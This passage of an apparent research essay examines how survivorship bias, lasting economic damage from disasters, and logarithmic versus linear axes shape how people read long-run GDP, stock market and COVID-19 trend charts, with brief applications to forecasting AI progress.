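The American GDP chart looks so smooth because the line kept returning to the same path. A ruler laid along the figures from before 1914 also runs through the figures from after 1950. Barro and Ursúa called this the "ruler test" and found that the United States was almost the only country to pass it. Even Canada narrowly failed. The United States also did well economically during both world wars, which were disasters for much of the rest of the world. Barro and Ursúa concluded that American prospects are better judged from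 global experience, because one country has few disasters and luck probably dominates such a small sample.

The US growth rate is much less unusual than its steadiness. US GDP per person grew by an average of 2.2% a year, compared with 2.0% across 32 countries with long records. Relying on US data therefore makes the trend only slightly too steep. The larger error is that it understates the risk of disasters. Almost any of these countries would give a forecaster a growth rate of about 2%, but only the US chart looks like a straight line.

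World totals can hide a national disaster too. If a country that produces 2% of the world's output loses half its output in a year while every other country grows by 2%, world output still rises by about 1%, which looks like a slow year on a plot. The total falls clearly only when a disaster hits a very large economy or many economies at once.

Economists have relied heavily on the long-run GDP figures that Angus Maddison assembled, but he often filled gaps in the data with guesses. He assumed that Mexican GDP followed a smooth trend from 1910 to 1919, a decade that included the country's revolution and civil war, and he drew a straight line for Germany in 1944–46. Barro and Ursúa replaced such guesses with better estimates, which show a GDP disaster of 12% and a consumption disaster of 25% in Mexico, and the 74% collapse in Germany. Changing the axis on a plot of the old figures would not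 have revealed the full size of these disasters.

The corrections changed individual countries' histories much more than the overall odds of disaster. Using Maddison's figures, Barro had earlier estimated the annual chance of a fall of at least 15% at 1.7%. With the new data, the estimate was 1.9%.

Countries with the worst economic disasters are also the hardest to include. Barro and Ursúa left Malaysia and Singapore out of the estimates because neither has figures for parts of the 1940s. Using only the years with data would have made both countries look safer than they were. By 2011, the researchers had added China, Egypt, Russia and Turkey. Russian consumption fell by 71% during the First World War, the revolution and the civil war, and by 58% in the Second World War. China's GDP fell by 50% between 1936 and 1946.

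These four countries had 25 GDP disasters, or about six each, compared with an average of about four in the original 36. This is direct evidence of selection, since the countries whose records took longest to reconstruct had more disasters on average. But adding them changed the total only slightly, because there were only four. The enlarged set of 40 countries had 183 GDP disasters, with the same average size of 21%.

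### Stock markets that survived

Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) studied the same problem in share prices. In *Survival*, they modelled a market whose value moves randomly around an upward trend and which disappears if its value ever falls to a floor. Anyone who studies only the surviving markets will overestimate the return that investors could have expected at the start. The error grows as the floor rises, because more markets disappear.

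Survivorship bias also makes histories look more stable. Goetzmann (2000) explained in *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History* that series that wander to extremes are less likely to last than series that return to their usual level, so the survivors seem to have a natural tendency to recover. The same effect might explain some of the apparent stability of a country that passes the ruler test. The parallel is loose because a country usually keeps producing GDP figures after a deep slump, while a market that closes for good stops producing prices.

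In *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Jorion and Goetzmann (1999) collected share prices from 39 markets to see how unusual the American market was. From 1921 to 1996, American prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, the most of any country. The median for the others was 0.8%. Over 75 years, the American rate multiplies an investment about 24-fold, before dividends, while the median rate doesn't quite double it.

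The median overstates the gap for an investor who held shares in every market, because some of the weakest markets were small. Weighted by GDP, markets outside the United States rose by 3.4% a year, about one percentage point less than the American market. Goetzmann thought this difference was too small to explain why shares have returned so much more than safe assets, but large enough to make the American market's history an optimistic guide.

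Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, objected that survival can't produce a large bias unless markets were very likely to fail. In the simple case where failure wipes investors out and a market has a chance S of lasting T years, ignoring the failures raises the apparent return by about −ln(S)/T a year. For this bias to reach two percentage points a year over 75 years, S must be about 22%, so someone in 1921 would have had to give the American market a 78% chance of total failure, which seems too high.

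However, a market can do badly without failing completely. In *Is the United States a Lucky Survivor?*, van Binsbergen, Hua and colleagues (2025) used other countries' crashes to estimate the risk American investors had faced. They found that survivorship explained about a third of the extra return on American shares over the past century. Part of the effect came from crashes that could have happened but didn't, and part from changes in share prices as investors learned about the danger. This fits Li and Xu's objection reasonably well, since it leaves about two-thirds of the extra return for other explanations.

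### Extinction and the anthropic shadow

Historians elsewhere can eventually reconstruct a country's collapse, but nobody would be left to reconstruct human extinction. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that this biases estimates of natural risks such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Observers can exist only on a planet where no past event killed everyone, so the paper concluded that people who rely on the record of past events systematically underestimate the danger. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could be alive to observe.

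The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He imagines that a supervolcano has, for example, a 20% chance of erupting in each generation, and that life has a 50% chance of surviving each eruption. Among planets that still have life, eruptions will on average have happened in only 11% of generations, because many of the planets with more eruptions are dead. So far, this supports the idea of a shadow.

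But survival is also evidence about the eruption rate. Life on a planet with an eruption rate of 20% has a 90% chance of surviving each generation, compared with 94% at a rate of 11%. After 100 generations, the safer planet is more than 100 times as likely to still have life. Someone who finds themselves alive should therefore lean towards the lower rate, and Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out.

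The algebra is short. The probability that life lasts n generations and sees k eruptions is proportional to

(PQ)^k × (1 − P)^(n−k)

The factor Q^k does not depend on P, so it does not affect an observer's comparison of possible values of P. The rest of the expression is the probability of getting k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability P. The best estimate of P is therefore k/n, the frequency in the record, as it would be for the coin.

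The dispute is about whether people may count their own existence as evidence. Thomas compares two studies of a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who follow the diet, the fact that none of them died of a heart attack is no evidence that the diet works, because the researcher chose them for having survived. If the researcher picks ten people at random when they are young and all of them reach 100, that is good evidence for the diet. Believers in the anthropic shadow think humanity's position is more like the first study. Thomas thinks that people's inability to observe a different past doesn't settle the matter by itself, and that the long survival of life is evidence that deadly natural events are rare.

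Thomas has the stronger argument in his simple model, but the model is of little use for forecasting AI. A record without catastrophes is evidence only about dangers that existed during the period it covers. Supervolcanoes have existed throughout the history of life, so billions of years of survival are some evidence about the risk from them. Thomas himself says there is little evidence to go on when a catastrophe would come from a new technology. There were no AI systems for most of the years since 1870, so humanity's survival through those years is almost no evidence about the risk from AI.

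## Whether economies return to their old trend after a disaster

Economists have argued since the early 1980s about how often disasters do lasting damage to output, an effect they call hysteresis. The answer affects how a forecaster should interpret a past fall in output on a plot and what to expect after the next one.

### Two pictures of the same fall

In one model, output has a fixed trend. A war or a recession pushes it below the trend for a while, and then it grows faster than usual until it catches up. In the other, which statisticians call a random walk with drift, output grows by an average amount each year from its current level, so a bad year lowers output in every later year by the same proportion.

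A single equation covers both. Let the gap be the difference between the logarithm of output and the logarithm of its old trend. Then:

gap this year = ρ × gap last year + this year's shock

If ρ is 0.8, a fifth of the gap closes each year. If ρ is 0.95, closing half of it takes more than 13 years. If ρ is 1, only favorable later shocks can close it, a case economists call a unit root.

The table shows an economy with a trend growth rate of 2% a year. In year 0, a shock cuts its output to 90, from a trend level of 100. No other shocks follow.

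| Years after the fall | Old trend | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 110 | 107 | 102 | 99 |
| 10 | 122 | 121 | 114 | 110 |
| 25 | 164 | 164 | 159 | 148 |

If ρ is 0.8, a fifth of the gap to the old trend closes each year, so the economy grows about 4% in the first year after the fall, and after 25 years almost none of the damage remains. If there is a unit root (ρ = 1), growth returns immediately to 2%, but output stays permanently below the old trend.

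The two models also differ in how uncertain a long forecast should be. Suppose the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 3%. If ρ is 0.8, the standard deviation of output around its trend never exceeds 5% at any forecast horizon. With a unit root, the shocks accumulate, and the standard deviation reaches 15% after 25 years. Anyone who draws a narrow band around a long trend line is therefore assuming that economies return to their trend after a shock.

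### Testing for a unit root

Until the 1980s, most economists treated recessions as temporary departures from trend. Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, tested that view on 14 long American series, including output. Their test assumed a unit root unless the data clearly contradicted it. According to *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, a review by Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, the test rejected a unit root only for unemployment.

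If those series have unit roots, the common practice of fitting a line and calling every departure from it "the cycle" is a mistake, because many of those departures are permanent.

But failing to rule something out is weak evidence for it. The table shows why the test has trouble. Five years after the fall, an economy that will slowly recover is at 102 and one that never will is at 99, and an ordinary shock could easily be as large as that difference. The result can also depend on the statistical method. Cerra and colleagues report that under one set of starting assumptions, 11 of the 14 series appeared to return to trend, while under another, 7 of them appeared to have a unit root. *Unit Roots in Macroeconomic Time Series* concludes that existing data can't accurately show how much of the movement in US output is permanent.

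Pierre Perron proposed a different interpretation in 1989. Suppose a series follows a straight line for decades, drops once, and then follows a parallel line. If a test allows for only one line, the later decades look like a permanent departure from it, which a unit root would also produce. Perron allowed for a one-time drop in the level of US output at the crash of 1929 and a change in its slope at the oil shock of 1973. With those breaks included, he could reject the unit root, which suggested that ordinary shocks fade.

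Perron's result gives little comfort to anyone worried about disasters, although it is often counted as evidence for a fixed trend. His trend looks stable because he moved the biggest shocks into the trend itself. He also knew when the breaks had happened, which nobody forecasting in 1928 did. Cerra and colleagues object that events like the Depression are usually what people want to understand, so it makes little sense to study persistence in data adjusted to exclude them.

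American data may be a poor guide to other countries. One measure of persistence is the variance of growth over many years, divided by the number of years and then by the variance of growth over one year. This ratio is 1 for a random walk and near 0 over long periods for a series that always returns to trend. In 1988, John Cochrane found a ratio of about one-third for the United States. In 1990, Timothy Cogley studied nine rich countries and found an average of 1.16 for those other than the United States. Barro and Ursúa found the same difference between the United States and other countries with their ruler test.

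### Following output after a crisis

The dispute became practical in March 2009, when forecasters had to decide what would follow the financial crisis. *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?* (Teulings and Zubanov, 2010) quotes the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president: "A key fact is that recessions are followed by rebound." The economist Gregory Mankiw, whose own research had found that output had little tendency to return to trend, disagreed. Paul Krugman replied that this unit-root argument involved "a bit of deliberate obtuseness", because it treated a severe recession like a slowdown in productivity.

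By then, Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, had already published a way around the shortage of American disasters. They used a panel of 190 countries, which gave them many crises with known dates, and estimated how growth usually changes after one begins. Their equation has this form:

g(t) = a + β₁g(t−1) + … + β₄g(t−4) + δ₀D(t) + … + δ₄D(t−4)

Here g is a country's growth rate, a is a constant for that country, and D is 1 in the year a crisis starts and 0 otherwise. The δ terms measure the direct effect of the crisis in its first year and the next four. The β terms carry the effect forward, because slow growth in one year tends to affect growth in the following years. To trace the damage, one runs the equation with and without a crisis and adds up the differences in growth.

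The economist Hannes Mueller re-estimated the equation for banking crises using the same data. In his estimates, growth is 2.2 percentage points lower in the year the crisis starts, 3.4 points lower in the next and 1.7 points lower in the one after that. Four years after the start, output is about 8.5% below where it would have been. Growth then runs slightly above normal for a few years, but output recovers less than one percentage point of the loss. The long-run loss is about 7.7%, which is the sum of the δ terms divided by one minus the sum of the β terms, or −6.0/(1 − 0.22).

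In their own summary, *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, Cerra and Saxena (2018) give a somewhat larger figure for banking crises, a lasting loss of 10% of output. The loss was 5% after balance-of-payments crises, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, and 15% when both kinds happened together. Growth usually returned to its old rate after these crises, but there was no period of faster growth to bring output back to its old path.

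Teulings and Zubanov worried that this method could find permanent damage where there was none. The β terms describe how growth behaves after shocks of every kind, and many of those shocks have lasting effects on output, so using these terms for a banking crisis partly builds in the assumption that its damage lasts too. In one of their made-up examples, the effect of a crisis disappears within a year, but the standard calculation shows it fading by little more than a third a year.

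They instead compared output at each horizon directly, without chaining yearly steps together, between countries that had just had a banking crisis and countries that hadn't, allowing for where each had started. In data covering 89 crises and 99 countries, the average loss was about 10% after five years, with little sign of recovery afterwards. The loss was 14% in Africa and 6% elsewhere. So the lasting loss after banking crises still appears with a method designed to be less biased towards finding one.

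The result for civil wars changed more. Cerra and Saxena had found that output partly rebounded after civil wars but not after financial crises. Mueller (2012), in a comment also titled *Growth Dynamics*, pointed out that they had marked every year of a war as a crisis year but then traced the effect of only one such year. In Mueller's reproduction, one year of war cuts output by about 6% at first and 3% in the long run. Five years in a row cut it by more than 20% before a slight recovery.

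Mueller put the average loss from a civil war at 18%, more than for any other crisis in the study. An International Growth Centre brief (IGC, 2016) uses the same figure for the fall in GDP per person during a four-year war. Six years after the war ends, the rebound has made up only about a sixth of the loss, and income is still 15 percentage points lower than it would have been without the war.

### Ordinary recessions

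Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers (2015), in *Inflation and Activity*, asked the same question about milder downturns. They studied 122 recessions in 23 advanced economies over about 50 years. For each, they fitted a trend to earlier data, leaving out the two years before the recession in case those years were a boom. They extended the trend and compared it with output three to seven years after the recession ended. They also lowered the extended line to allow for errors in its slope and for the slowdown in rich countries since the 1960s.

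Output was still below the lowered trend line after 69% of recessions. After about a third of all recessions, the shortfall was growing, which suggests a lower growth rate as well as a lower level. Because even a tiny shortfall counted, chance alone would have produced many of these cases, so a forecaster should compare the 69% with a little under half rather than zero.

A shortfall after a recession doesn't prove that the recession caused it. A jump in oil prices or a financial crisis could cause both. People might also realise that growth will be slower, cut their spending and so cause the recession. To separate these explanations, Blanchard and colleagues selected 28 recessions in which central banks had raised interest rates to reduce inflation. These recessions are the least likely to involve some other lasting problem, but 63% of them were still followed by a shortfall.

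That is some evidence that recessions themselves do lasting harm, but it is weak, because chance might have given 12 or 13 of the 28 recessions rather than about 18. Another of their results is evidence against it. In the 68 recessions that cut output by more than 2%, the later shortfall was typically one to two times as large as the original fall. If the recession alone had caused the shortfall, it should have been no larger than the fall, so something else was probably also holding output down.

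A temporary slump could plausibly do permanent damage in several ways. People who are out of work for a long time lose skills or stop looking for jobs. Firms put off investment and research, and some technologies arrive later. Blanchard and colleagues admitted that nobody had conclusively shown any of these to be important. The best evidence comes from comparisons within a country. Cerra and colleagues cite Danny Yagan's study of American local labour markets after the crisis of 2007–09. It found that for each extra percentage point of unemployment the crisis brought to an area, the share of working-age people with jobs there fell by more than 0.3 points.

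### World wars and depressions

Unlike these studies, *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2013) includes the worst disasters of the twentieth century. It uses consumption per person in 24 countries since 1890, from data that Barro and Ursúa collected.

Their model divides consumption into a potential level, a temporary gap and some noise. In each year of a disaster, one shock permanently changes the potential level, and another temporarily lowers actual consumption. The gap then closes by a constant fraction each year. The permanent shock can be zero or even positive, since a war might lead to better institutions, so the model doesn't assume that disasters do lasting harm.

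Nakamura and colleagues estimated that each year of a disaster brings a temporary shock to consumption averaging 11.1% and a permanent one averaging 2.5%. A typical disaster lasts six years. Consumption falls 27% below its old path at the worst point and ends up 14% below it, so about half of the fall is permanent.

Long-run losses vary widely around the average. The Second World War lowered French consumption by only about 7% in the long run, which was typical of many European countries. South Korea's long-run loss was 48%, from what the model treats as a single disaster from 1940 to 1960, covering the world war and the Korean War. Someone who knows only that a disaster has just begun should therefore be very unsure how it will end. In the model, there is a real chance that 20 to 25 years later, consumption will still be less than half of what it would have been without the disaster.

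The estimate that half of the fall is permanent also changed as the research went on. In an early draft, the same four economists (Ursua, Steinsson and colleagues, 2008) put the average fall at 19% and the permanent share at two-thirds. That gives a lasting loss of about 13%, compared with about 15% in the later version. Their estimate of the lasting loss therefore hardly changed, even though their estimate of the average fall changed a lot.

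So nearly all of the damage from financial crises seems to be lasting, compared with about half for the great disasters. One reason for the difference is that Cerra and Saxena's data begin in 1960 and so, as Nakamura and colleagues note, miss both world wars and the Depression. Another is that consumption can rise quickly when war production ends, as it did in the United States after 1944, whereas after a banking crisis there is no war production to shift to consumer goods.

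But economies don't reliably recover from wars. *The Economic Consequences of War*, covering 115 conflicts in 145 countries over the past 75 years, reports an average fall in GDP of 13%, with no recovery even after a decade. Western Europe's recovery after 1945 may be an exception, and it may be why the older disasters look half reversible.

How much recovery a study finds also depends on its baseline. Nakamura and colleagues gave each country its own trend growth rate for 1946–72, when many grew unusually fast. Some of the growth they attributed to a faster trend could be counted as recovery instead.

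### The case for recovery

The United States after the Depression is the best-known example of an economy that returned to its old trend. Milton Friedman thought economies normally behave this way. He compared output to a string stretched along the underside of a board and plucked downwards at random. The harder the pluck, the further the string springs back, but it can't rise above the board.

Later studies found such a rebound in US data, where deep recessions do tend to precede strong recoveries, but the effect was very small in most other countries. Even the American evidence is less clear than it looks, because it rests largely on one episode, the recovery from the Depression. Cerra and colleagues note that economists widely credit the rapid growth of the 1940s to military spending. On that view, output rose because of a second enormous shock rather than recovering by itself. Nakamura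 and colleagues, who measured consumption, put the lasting American loss from the Depression at 14%.

Donald Davis and David Weinstein reported in 2002 that cities mostly recovered from very large shocks such as bombing, and Nakamura and colleagues cite this as evidence of recovery. But a city can regain its size because people move back to a good harbour or railway junction. It can recover its old share of a country's population while the whole country remains poorer than it would have been without the disaster.

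Unemployment in Europe gives some support to the view that economies eventually return to their old trend. It rose in the 1970s and stayed high for so long that Blanchard and Summers (1986) described it as hysteresis, but it fell a long way in the following decades. The rise had looked permanent because it faded so slowly, and ten years of data after a banking crisis might make a temporary loss look permanent in the same way.

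A more basic objection is that the old trend was never sustainable. Suppose an economy can sustain growth of 2% a year but grows 4% a year for five years on borrowed money, ending up about 10% above its sustainable path. If a crisis then cuts output by 10%, the economy is roughly back on that path, but anyone who extrapolates from the boom will record a permanent loss of 10%.

Cerra and Saxena answer that countries don't typically boom before crises and recessions. Blanchard and colleagues tested the objection by also leaving out earlier years of unusually fast credit growth. The share of recessions with a lasting shortfall fell from 71% to 69% in one version and from 68% to 67% in the other. But the adjustment affected only 11 recessions, so it provides little evidence about the largest credit booms.

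The objection matters less to a forecaster, because extending the old trend was a mistake whether the crisis did the damage or exposed a trend that was already too high. Cerra and Saxena found strong evidence that forecasters were too optimistic about growth before financial crises. After 2008, output in the advanced economies stayed far below its earlier trend for more than a decade. Laurence Ball compared later estimates of what 23 economies could produce with the path expected in 2007, and found an average loss of 8.4%. The rebound fell short of what the Council predicted, although US productivity growth may have begun to slow before the crisis.

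### Lasting damage from pandemics

Epidemics are harder to judge. In *Economic Scarring*, Suphaphiphat and Shi (2022) applied Cerra and Saxena's method to 192 countries from 1970 to 2015 and found output losses ten years after civil wars, banking crises, currency crises and health crises. Losses averaged more than 10% for civil wars, over six times the loss for currency crises.

The health crises they studied were SARS, H1N1 influenza, MERS and Ebola, none of which disrupted the world economy as COVID-19 did. H1N1 also spread in 2009, during a global recession, so the estimate may include some damage from the banking crisis. Suphaphiphat and Shi wrote in December 2022 that many economies were still recovering from COVID-19 and that the war in Ukraine had already brought another shock. Anyone measuring the pandemic's lasting effect has to separate it from the effect of that war. Barro and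 Ursúa faced the same problem with the 1918 influenza and the First World War.

Older pandemics may have had effects that lasted much longer than ten years. Suphaphiphat and Shi cite a study of pandemics since the fourteenth century that found investment opportunities were depressed for many decades. One possible reason is that the dead leave their buildings and tools behind, so the survivors have less need to build more.

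### A lower line that looks like the old one

A level shift appears on a logarithmic plot as a small step between two parallel lines. On Jones's axis, a 10% step takes up 3% of the height. A plot of growth rates hides the loss even more, because it shows one bad year and then the usual 2% growth.

The loss, however, recurs every year. In the unit-root column of the table, output is 10 below the old trend in year 0, 12 below in year 10 and 16 below in year 25.

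A long-run trend line already includes the average damage from past disasters, so a country that avoids them should end up above it. Suppose a disaster has a 3.5% chance of starting each year, as in Barro and Ursúa's count, and lowers output by 21%, and half of that loss is permanent. A country then has a 41% chance of avoiding disasters for 25 years, and if it does, it will finish about 10% above the historical trend. With one disaster it will finish close to the trend, and with two about 12% below it. The trend line can therefore be right on average and still look like a history without disasters, even though it reflects about one every 25 years.

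Forecasters can also hide a loss by re-estimating the trend afterward. Blanchard and colleagues avoided common smoothing methods that use data from both sides of a recession, because those methods bend the trend toward actual output, so output appears to return to it. Cerra and Saxena describe the same effect in official figures. After 2008, economists kept lowering their estimates of what the US economy could produce until the gap between those estimates and actual output closed. Including the weak years also made most advanced economies appear to have been producing well above their potential in 2007, just before the crisis, though there had been no signs of overheating at the time.

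## Experiments on how people read logarithmic graphs

Large economic falls have been common and have often done lasting damage, so a trend plot could badly mislead people who take its smoothness as a sign of safety. Most of the evidence on how people read logarithmic plots comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when newspapers and governments published curves of cases and deaths on both linear and logarithmic axes, and several research teams tested how the choice of axis affected readers.

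### The same deaths on two axes

*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) describes an April 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 US residents saw a graph of American COVID-19 deaths since mid-February. The experiment randomly assigned each person a linear or a logarithmic axis. Everyone answered questions about worry and policy before any that made them study the graph closely.

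One of the later questions asked whether deaths had risen more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. In the linear group, 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% in the log group. Guessing would have given about 50%, so many people in the log group were probably misreading the graph. On a similar question about an invented infection, the regression results imply that about 92% of the linear group and 10% of the log group were right. Both groups were about equally confident in their answers.

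Participants also predicted what the total number of deaths would be a week later, on 25 April. The total was 39,014 when the experiment began. Romano and colleagues reported in a blog post that the log group predicted 71,250 on average and the linear group 63,429. The actual figure was 54,256. Both averages were too high, the log group's by more, which is evidence against the view that logarithmic plots always reassure people.

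The log group predicted more deaths but said it was less worried about the health crisis. According to the blog post, the group may have worried less because the logarithmic curve looked flatter, as if the epidemic would soon end, and may have made higher short-term predictions because the graph's axis ran up to a higher number. The experiment couldn't test this explanation.

The effects on policy preferences were mixed. The log group was more supportive of closing non-essential businesses and more willing to wear masks, but it wanted businesses to reopen about two weeks sooner and was less willing to support a tax to pay for masks.

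The effects on attitudes are also much less certain than the effect on comprehension, which appears without any statistical adjustment. In a simple comparison of the two groups, chance alone would produce a difference in worry at least as large as the one observed about 8% of the time. The four policy differences appear only after adjusting for other factors, including whether people understood the graph and predicted accurately. But the axis had changed those answers, and adjusting for something the experiment changed can create a difference where there was none.

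A reader of the blog post objected that every comprehension question asked about change over about a week, which is easy to judge on a linear axis. The reader also pointed out that the logarithmic graph had no marks between 10,000 and 100,000, where the latest figures lay. Romano and colleagues agreed that different questions or a different logarithmic graph might have given better results.

### Ratings of danger

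Ryan and Evers (2020), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, found more consistent effects on attitudes. In their main study of attitudes, 891 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, saw curves of COVID-19 cases in four countries. Those who saw logarithmic axes expected less growth, thought the virus less dangerous, supported restrictions less and intended to wear masks less often than those who saw linear axes.

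The choice of axis had a modest effect on perceived danger. In a smaller study described in their supplement, Ryan and Evers found that people rated growth at 5.3 out of 7 on linear axes and 4.5 on logarithmic ones, but rated danger at 5.85 and 5.67 respectively. The axis made no difference to whether these participants intended to wear masks.

Although a danger rating has no correct answer, Ryan and Evers argue that the lower ratings here were a mistake, because people who learned how to read logarithmic graphs became more worried. In another study, with 739 participants, they showed some people a video of under two minutes about the two kinds of axis and the rest a video about painting. The lesson probably halved the effect of the axis on growth ratings and removed about two-thirds of its effect on danger ratings, though this depends on how one reads their regression coefficients.

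The article's title is harder to justify for forecasts. Ryan and Evers reported larger errors on logarithmic axes, but the tests they had planned in advance found no significant difference. They then changed how they handled extreme answers, which they thought the original plan had dealt with badly. The logarithmic axis also made overestimates more common in one study and less common in another. In both studies, about two-thirds or more of the forecasts were too low on both axes, whereas both of Romano's groups were too high on average.

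One of their supplementary studies compared countries whose cases still formed a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis with countries whose line had begun to flatten. The logarithmic axis lowered growth ratings about equally for both. Its effect on danger ratings was significantly larger for the flattening lines, and the coefficients suggest that it was close to zero for the straight ones. Ryan and Evers concluded that the effect was much the same regardless of slope, but their results could also mean that people found the flattening reassuring. If so, a straight line on a plot of AI progress might not reassure them in the same way.

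### An experiment that found no effect

Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020 for *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support* (2020). One group saw a linear graph of Canadian COVID-19 cases, another a logarithmic graph, and a third no graph. All three groups supported the instruction to stay at home about equally and had similar expectations about when nearly everyone could return to work.

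The logarithmic line in this experiment was nearly straight, so the result fits the idea that a line reassures people mainly when it flattens. But the lack of an effect has simpler explanations. More than half of the participants gave the stay-at-home policy the highest possible score, which left little room for a more alarming graph to raise support. Sevi and colleagues suggested that Canadians had already made up their minds, or had already seen many graphs of both kinds. Seeing no graph made no difference either, so the experiment is weak evidence that the choice of axis is harmless.

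### Scientists misread them too

*Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of members of the Ecological Society of America. On the overall measure, 93% interpreted graphs correctly when both axes were linear, but only 56% did when both were logarithmic. On one question, the figures were 86% and 9%. The economist Irving Fisher, an early enthusiast for logarithmic scales, wrote in 1917, "When one is once accustomed to it, it never misleads" (quoted by Romano and colleagues). The test results suggest otherwise, because ecologists ought to be accustomed to logarithmic scales. In 2015, 22% of the papers published in the journal *Ecology* had at least one logarithmic axis.

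People's confidence did not indicate whether they understood the graphs. In *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, an account of the project, Menge recalled that a journal had rejected an earlier version of the paper partly because a referee misread its logarithmic axes.

These results come from graphs with two logarithmic axes, like many charts of an AI model's error against its computing power. The survey didn't include graphs with one logarithmic axis, the usual form of a trend plot, so readers' error rates on those could be quite different.

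In an earlier report on the survey, *Log(arithms) are confusing, but we consume them like a band of beavers*, Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2017) found that 98–99% of ecologists could tell whether a population was rising or falling on either kind of scale. On linear scales, 86% correctly judged which of two populations changed more steeply, but only 32% did on logarithmic scales. A scientist would therefore probably recognise a long decline on a logarithmic plot, but might badly misjudge how steep it was. The survey didn't test whether people notice a brief fall within a long rise.

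### Linear axes hide growth

Linear axes can also mislead readers. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, often because they expect a quantity to keep rising by the same amount when it is rising by the same percentage. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias, and Wagenaar and Sagaria documented it in 1975. They found that neither mathematical sophistication nor experience with growth processes reduced it.

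The bias can affect how people see the past as well as the future. In a study from March 2020, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, people estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their estimates rose in almost a straight line and understated the growth by 46%.

A logarithmic axis can help people extend exponential trends because it turns them into straight lines, which people extend well. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend straight and exponential trends. Participants extended straight trends precisely and with little bias, but often underestimated exponential ones. A logarithmic axis reduced the underestimation, although participants using it overestimated growth when the points followed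 the curve exactly.

In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. Forecasts for the slowest-growing virus, whose cases grew by an average of 31% a day, were close to correct on logarithmic axes but much too low on linear axes.

For the three fastest-growing viruses, people underestimated future cases most when a linear axis ran up to 10,000 cases instead of 1,000, as it would need to if the graph also showed a more advanced outbreak. The taller axis compressed the early growth so much that it looked harmless. On logarithmic axes, the range made no difference to the forecasts. A linear chart of AI progress can compress growth in the same way if one system is far ahead of the others.

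### Why the results conflict

Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, proposed that the studies disagree because they set different tasks. They tested this on 95 students in Lithuania, who each saw invented case figures for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. The table shows the percentage who answered each question correctly.

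| Task | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of new cases in Spain on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say when Spanish cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say whether Czech cases would grow like Spain's or Finland's | 60% | 96% |

Students who saw a linear axis were much better at describing the data, while those who saw a logarithmic axis were much better at choosing the likely path. When asked to forecast a number, the linear group guessed too low and the logarithmic group guessed too high.

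The difference between tasks explains much of the conflict, but not why Romano's log group also made worse forecasts, or why the axis affected attitudes in some studies and not in others. The timing of Romano's experiment may help explain the worse forecasts. By mid-April 2020, the curve of American deaths was flattening on a logarithmic axis, which means deaths were no longer growing at a steady exponential rate. In that situation, exponential growth bias does less harm, and a linear axis makes it easier to extend the curve by eye.

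Melnik-Leroy and colleagues then gave the students a short lesson and asked the same questions again. On the logarithmic axis, the share who knew when Spanish cases had risen more went from 42% to 73% among language students and 96% among computer science students. But practice or better labels could explain part of the gain, because every student received the lesson and the second set of graphs had more labels and gridlines.

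The study also suggests that a logarithmic scale could stress the importance of growth and a linear one could play it down. A commenter on Romano's blog post instead advised using a linear graph to scare the public and a logarithmic one to reassure it. Some evidence supports each view, since people often forecast more growth from logarithmic graphs but may still feel less threatened by them.

### What carries over to AI forecasts

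Exponential growth bias matters far more for AI capabilities than for income. Suppose someone makes a forecast by extending the latest slope of a linear plot in a straight line. If income grows 2% a year, their forecast for 25 years ahead is only about 9% too low. If AI systems' time horizons keep doubling every seven months, they grow 64-fold in three and a half years, but the forecast is for about fivefold growth, which is 92% too low. This gives people who worry about rapid AI progress a good reason to prefer a logarithmic plot.

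However, Ryan and Evers' results suggest that people who see that plot might feel less urgency, even if their forecasts are better. The experiments are most relevant when the danger is a rise in the plotted quantity, as it was in the pandemic. In a plot of income per person, the danger is a fall, so the experiments are much weaker evidence about how people read it.

The closest evidence on noticing a trend break comes from experiments in which people try to pick the odd plot out of a set. Robinson, Howard and Vanderplas (2025) used this method with exponential curves in *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data*. An early summary from Graphics Group @ ISU (2021) reports that people spotted large differences in curvature equally well on linear and logarithmic scales, but generally spotted slight differences better on a logarithmic scale.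 They also found it easier to pick out a curve among straight lines than a straight line among curves. A logarithmic axis may therefore make a gradual change in the growth rate easier to see.

None of these experiments asked people to find a drawdown within a rising trend or estimate the risk of an outcome missing from the data, and none used a chart of AI progress. No other published experiment appears to have done any of these things either, so the claim that logarithmic plots make readers overlook past disasters is untested.

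### An experiment that would settle it

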